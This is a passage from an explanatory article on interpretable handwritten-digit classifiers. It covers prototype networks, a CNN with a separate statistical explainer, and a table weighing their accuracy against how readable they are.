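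The pictures can also mislead. One of Li and colleagues' prototypes looks like a 2, but its weight for 2 is only −2.69, compared with −4.82 for 7 and −4.14 for 8, so an image's closeness to it favours 7 and 8 more than 2. *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* (2025) found a clearer case in a network that separates 0s from all other digits with 99.83 per cent accuracy. One of its four prototypes was clearly a 0, but its weights favoured "other" by about two to one. The twelve test images closest to that prototype were all 0s, and the network still classified them correctly because its answer depends on the distances to all four prototypes.

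The same paper reports an experiment that fixed the prototypes at random values and trained only the rest of a ten-digit network. Accuracy stayed about the same, and the decoder still produced sharp digits. A sharp image is therefore weak evidence that a prototype has learned anything, because the encoder and decoder can adapt to whatever values the prototypes have.

Later prototype networks, such as ProtoPNet, compare parts of the image instead of the whole. Rudin presents ProtoPNet as an example of an interpretable image classifier, but in Kim and colleagues' study using bird images, people who saw its explanations still accepted more than half of its wrong answers. Explanations built into a model can have the same trouble helping people as explanations added afterwards.

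### A network with a separate explainer

Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras (2024), in *Learning local discrete features in explainable-by-design convolutional neural networks*, get closest to the accuracy record. Their best network has 750,000 parameters and is 99.80 per cent accurate. It misclassifies 20 images, compared with 17 for Byerly and colleagues' best single network. Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras's best design averaged 99.74 per cent over ten training runs.

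The network has an extra step that strengthens the largest responses at each position in the image. After training, a program ranks the units that respond most strongly at each position. An algorithm designed to find recurring patterns in DNA then groups these rankings into at most 96 types for each level of the network. Finally, a simple statistical model estimates the digit from the types that occur in an image, ignoring where they occur.

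This is a post-hoc explanation, since the statistical model is separate from the network and comes after training. Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras measured how often the statistical model gave the same answer as a smaller version of the network. With types from the last of eight levels, the two agreed on 99.62 per cent of the test images. Agreement fell to 53 per cent with types from the fifth level and to 9.8 per cent with types from the first, which is no better than guessing.

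The statistical model agreed with the smaller network on 99.62 per cent of the images. But the network was 99.58 per cent accurate, so the description "it outputs the correct digit" would agree with it on only four fewer images in 10,000. The model's types also have no names, and a person has to guess what each one stands for from heat maps and fragments of digits.

### Accuracy against readability

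The table lists these recognisers in order of accuracy, with the linear classifier and the small convolutional network for comparison. The sizes of the tree, the property classifiers and the prototype network were calculated from their descriptions. The prototype network's size excludes the decoder, which it does not need for classifying.

| Recogniser | Accuracy (%) | Size | What a person can read |
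|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 92.50 | 7,850 parameters | Everything, as ten pictures |
| Hyperblocks (Snyder and colleagues) | 94.4 | 1.43 million ranges | Any single rule, with about 564 ranges |
| Property classifiers (Whitten and colleagues) | 95.5–96.1 | About 1.2 million parameters | Which properties voted for the answer |
| Soft decision tree (Frosst and Hinton) | 96.76 | About 200,000 parameters | Eight filters for each decision |
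| Template network (Satkiewicz) | About 98 | About 20,000 parameters | 50 templates and their weights |
| Tsetlin machine | 98.2, or 99.4 at best with patches | 40,000 clauses without patches | Any single clause |
| Small convolutional network | 99.22 | 34,826 parameters | Very little |
| Prototype network (Li and colleagues) | 99.22 | About 22,000 parameters | 15 typical digits and 150 weights |
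| Network with separate explainer (Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras) | 99.80 | 750,000 parameters | Unnamed types of feature |

Accuracy does not fall steadily as models become smaller or more readable. Satkiewicz's network is more accurate than the hyperblock rules, though it is easier to read and far smaller. The models also differ in more than their design. Li and colleagues, for example, trained on randomly distorted copies of the digits, which usually improves accuracy whether or not the network is readable.

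Comparisons within a single study are fairer, and they suggest a trade-off between accuracy and readability. Frosst and Hinton lost about 2.5 percentage points of accuracy by replacing their network with a tree. Whitten and colleagues lost about 2 points when they left out the unexplained classifier. Li and colleagues lost almost nothing, but they made only the final step readable. On this evidence, accuracy falls more when the whole path from pixels to digit is made readable than when only the last step is.

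The convolutional Tsetlin machine is the main exception. Its accuracy exceeds 99 per cent, and a person can check every step of its calculation. Whether it counts as interpretable depends on whether a person must be able to take in all its rules together or only read each one.

"Interpretable" means something different in nearly every row. It can mean that each rule is legible, that few parts matter for any one decision, that the model compares images with familiar digits, or that its inputs have names. Rudin accepts that the meaning has to vary with the task. For tables of data, she notes that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. Of the recognisers above 93 per cent, only the tree comes close to that limit for a single decision, but each of its eight filters has 784 weights.

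A flexible definition makes the trade-off too easy to deny, because a designer can call a model interpretable if any part of it is readable. The prediction test that Colin and colleagues used for heat maps would suit every row, with altered digits, such as 4s with the gap partly closed, as the new images. Satkiewicz's templates would probably allow reasonable guesses, since they show where the ink should be. A sentence crediting the endpoint property would help much less, because closing the gap removes endpoints and the sentence doesn't show how the classifier uses them.
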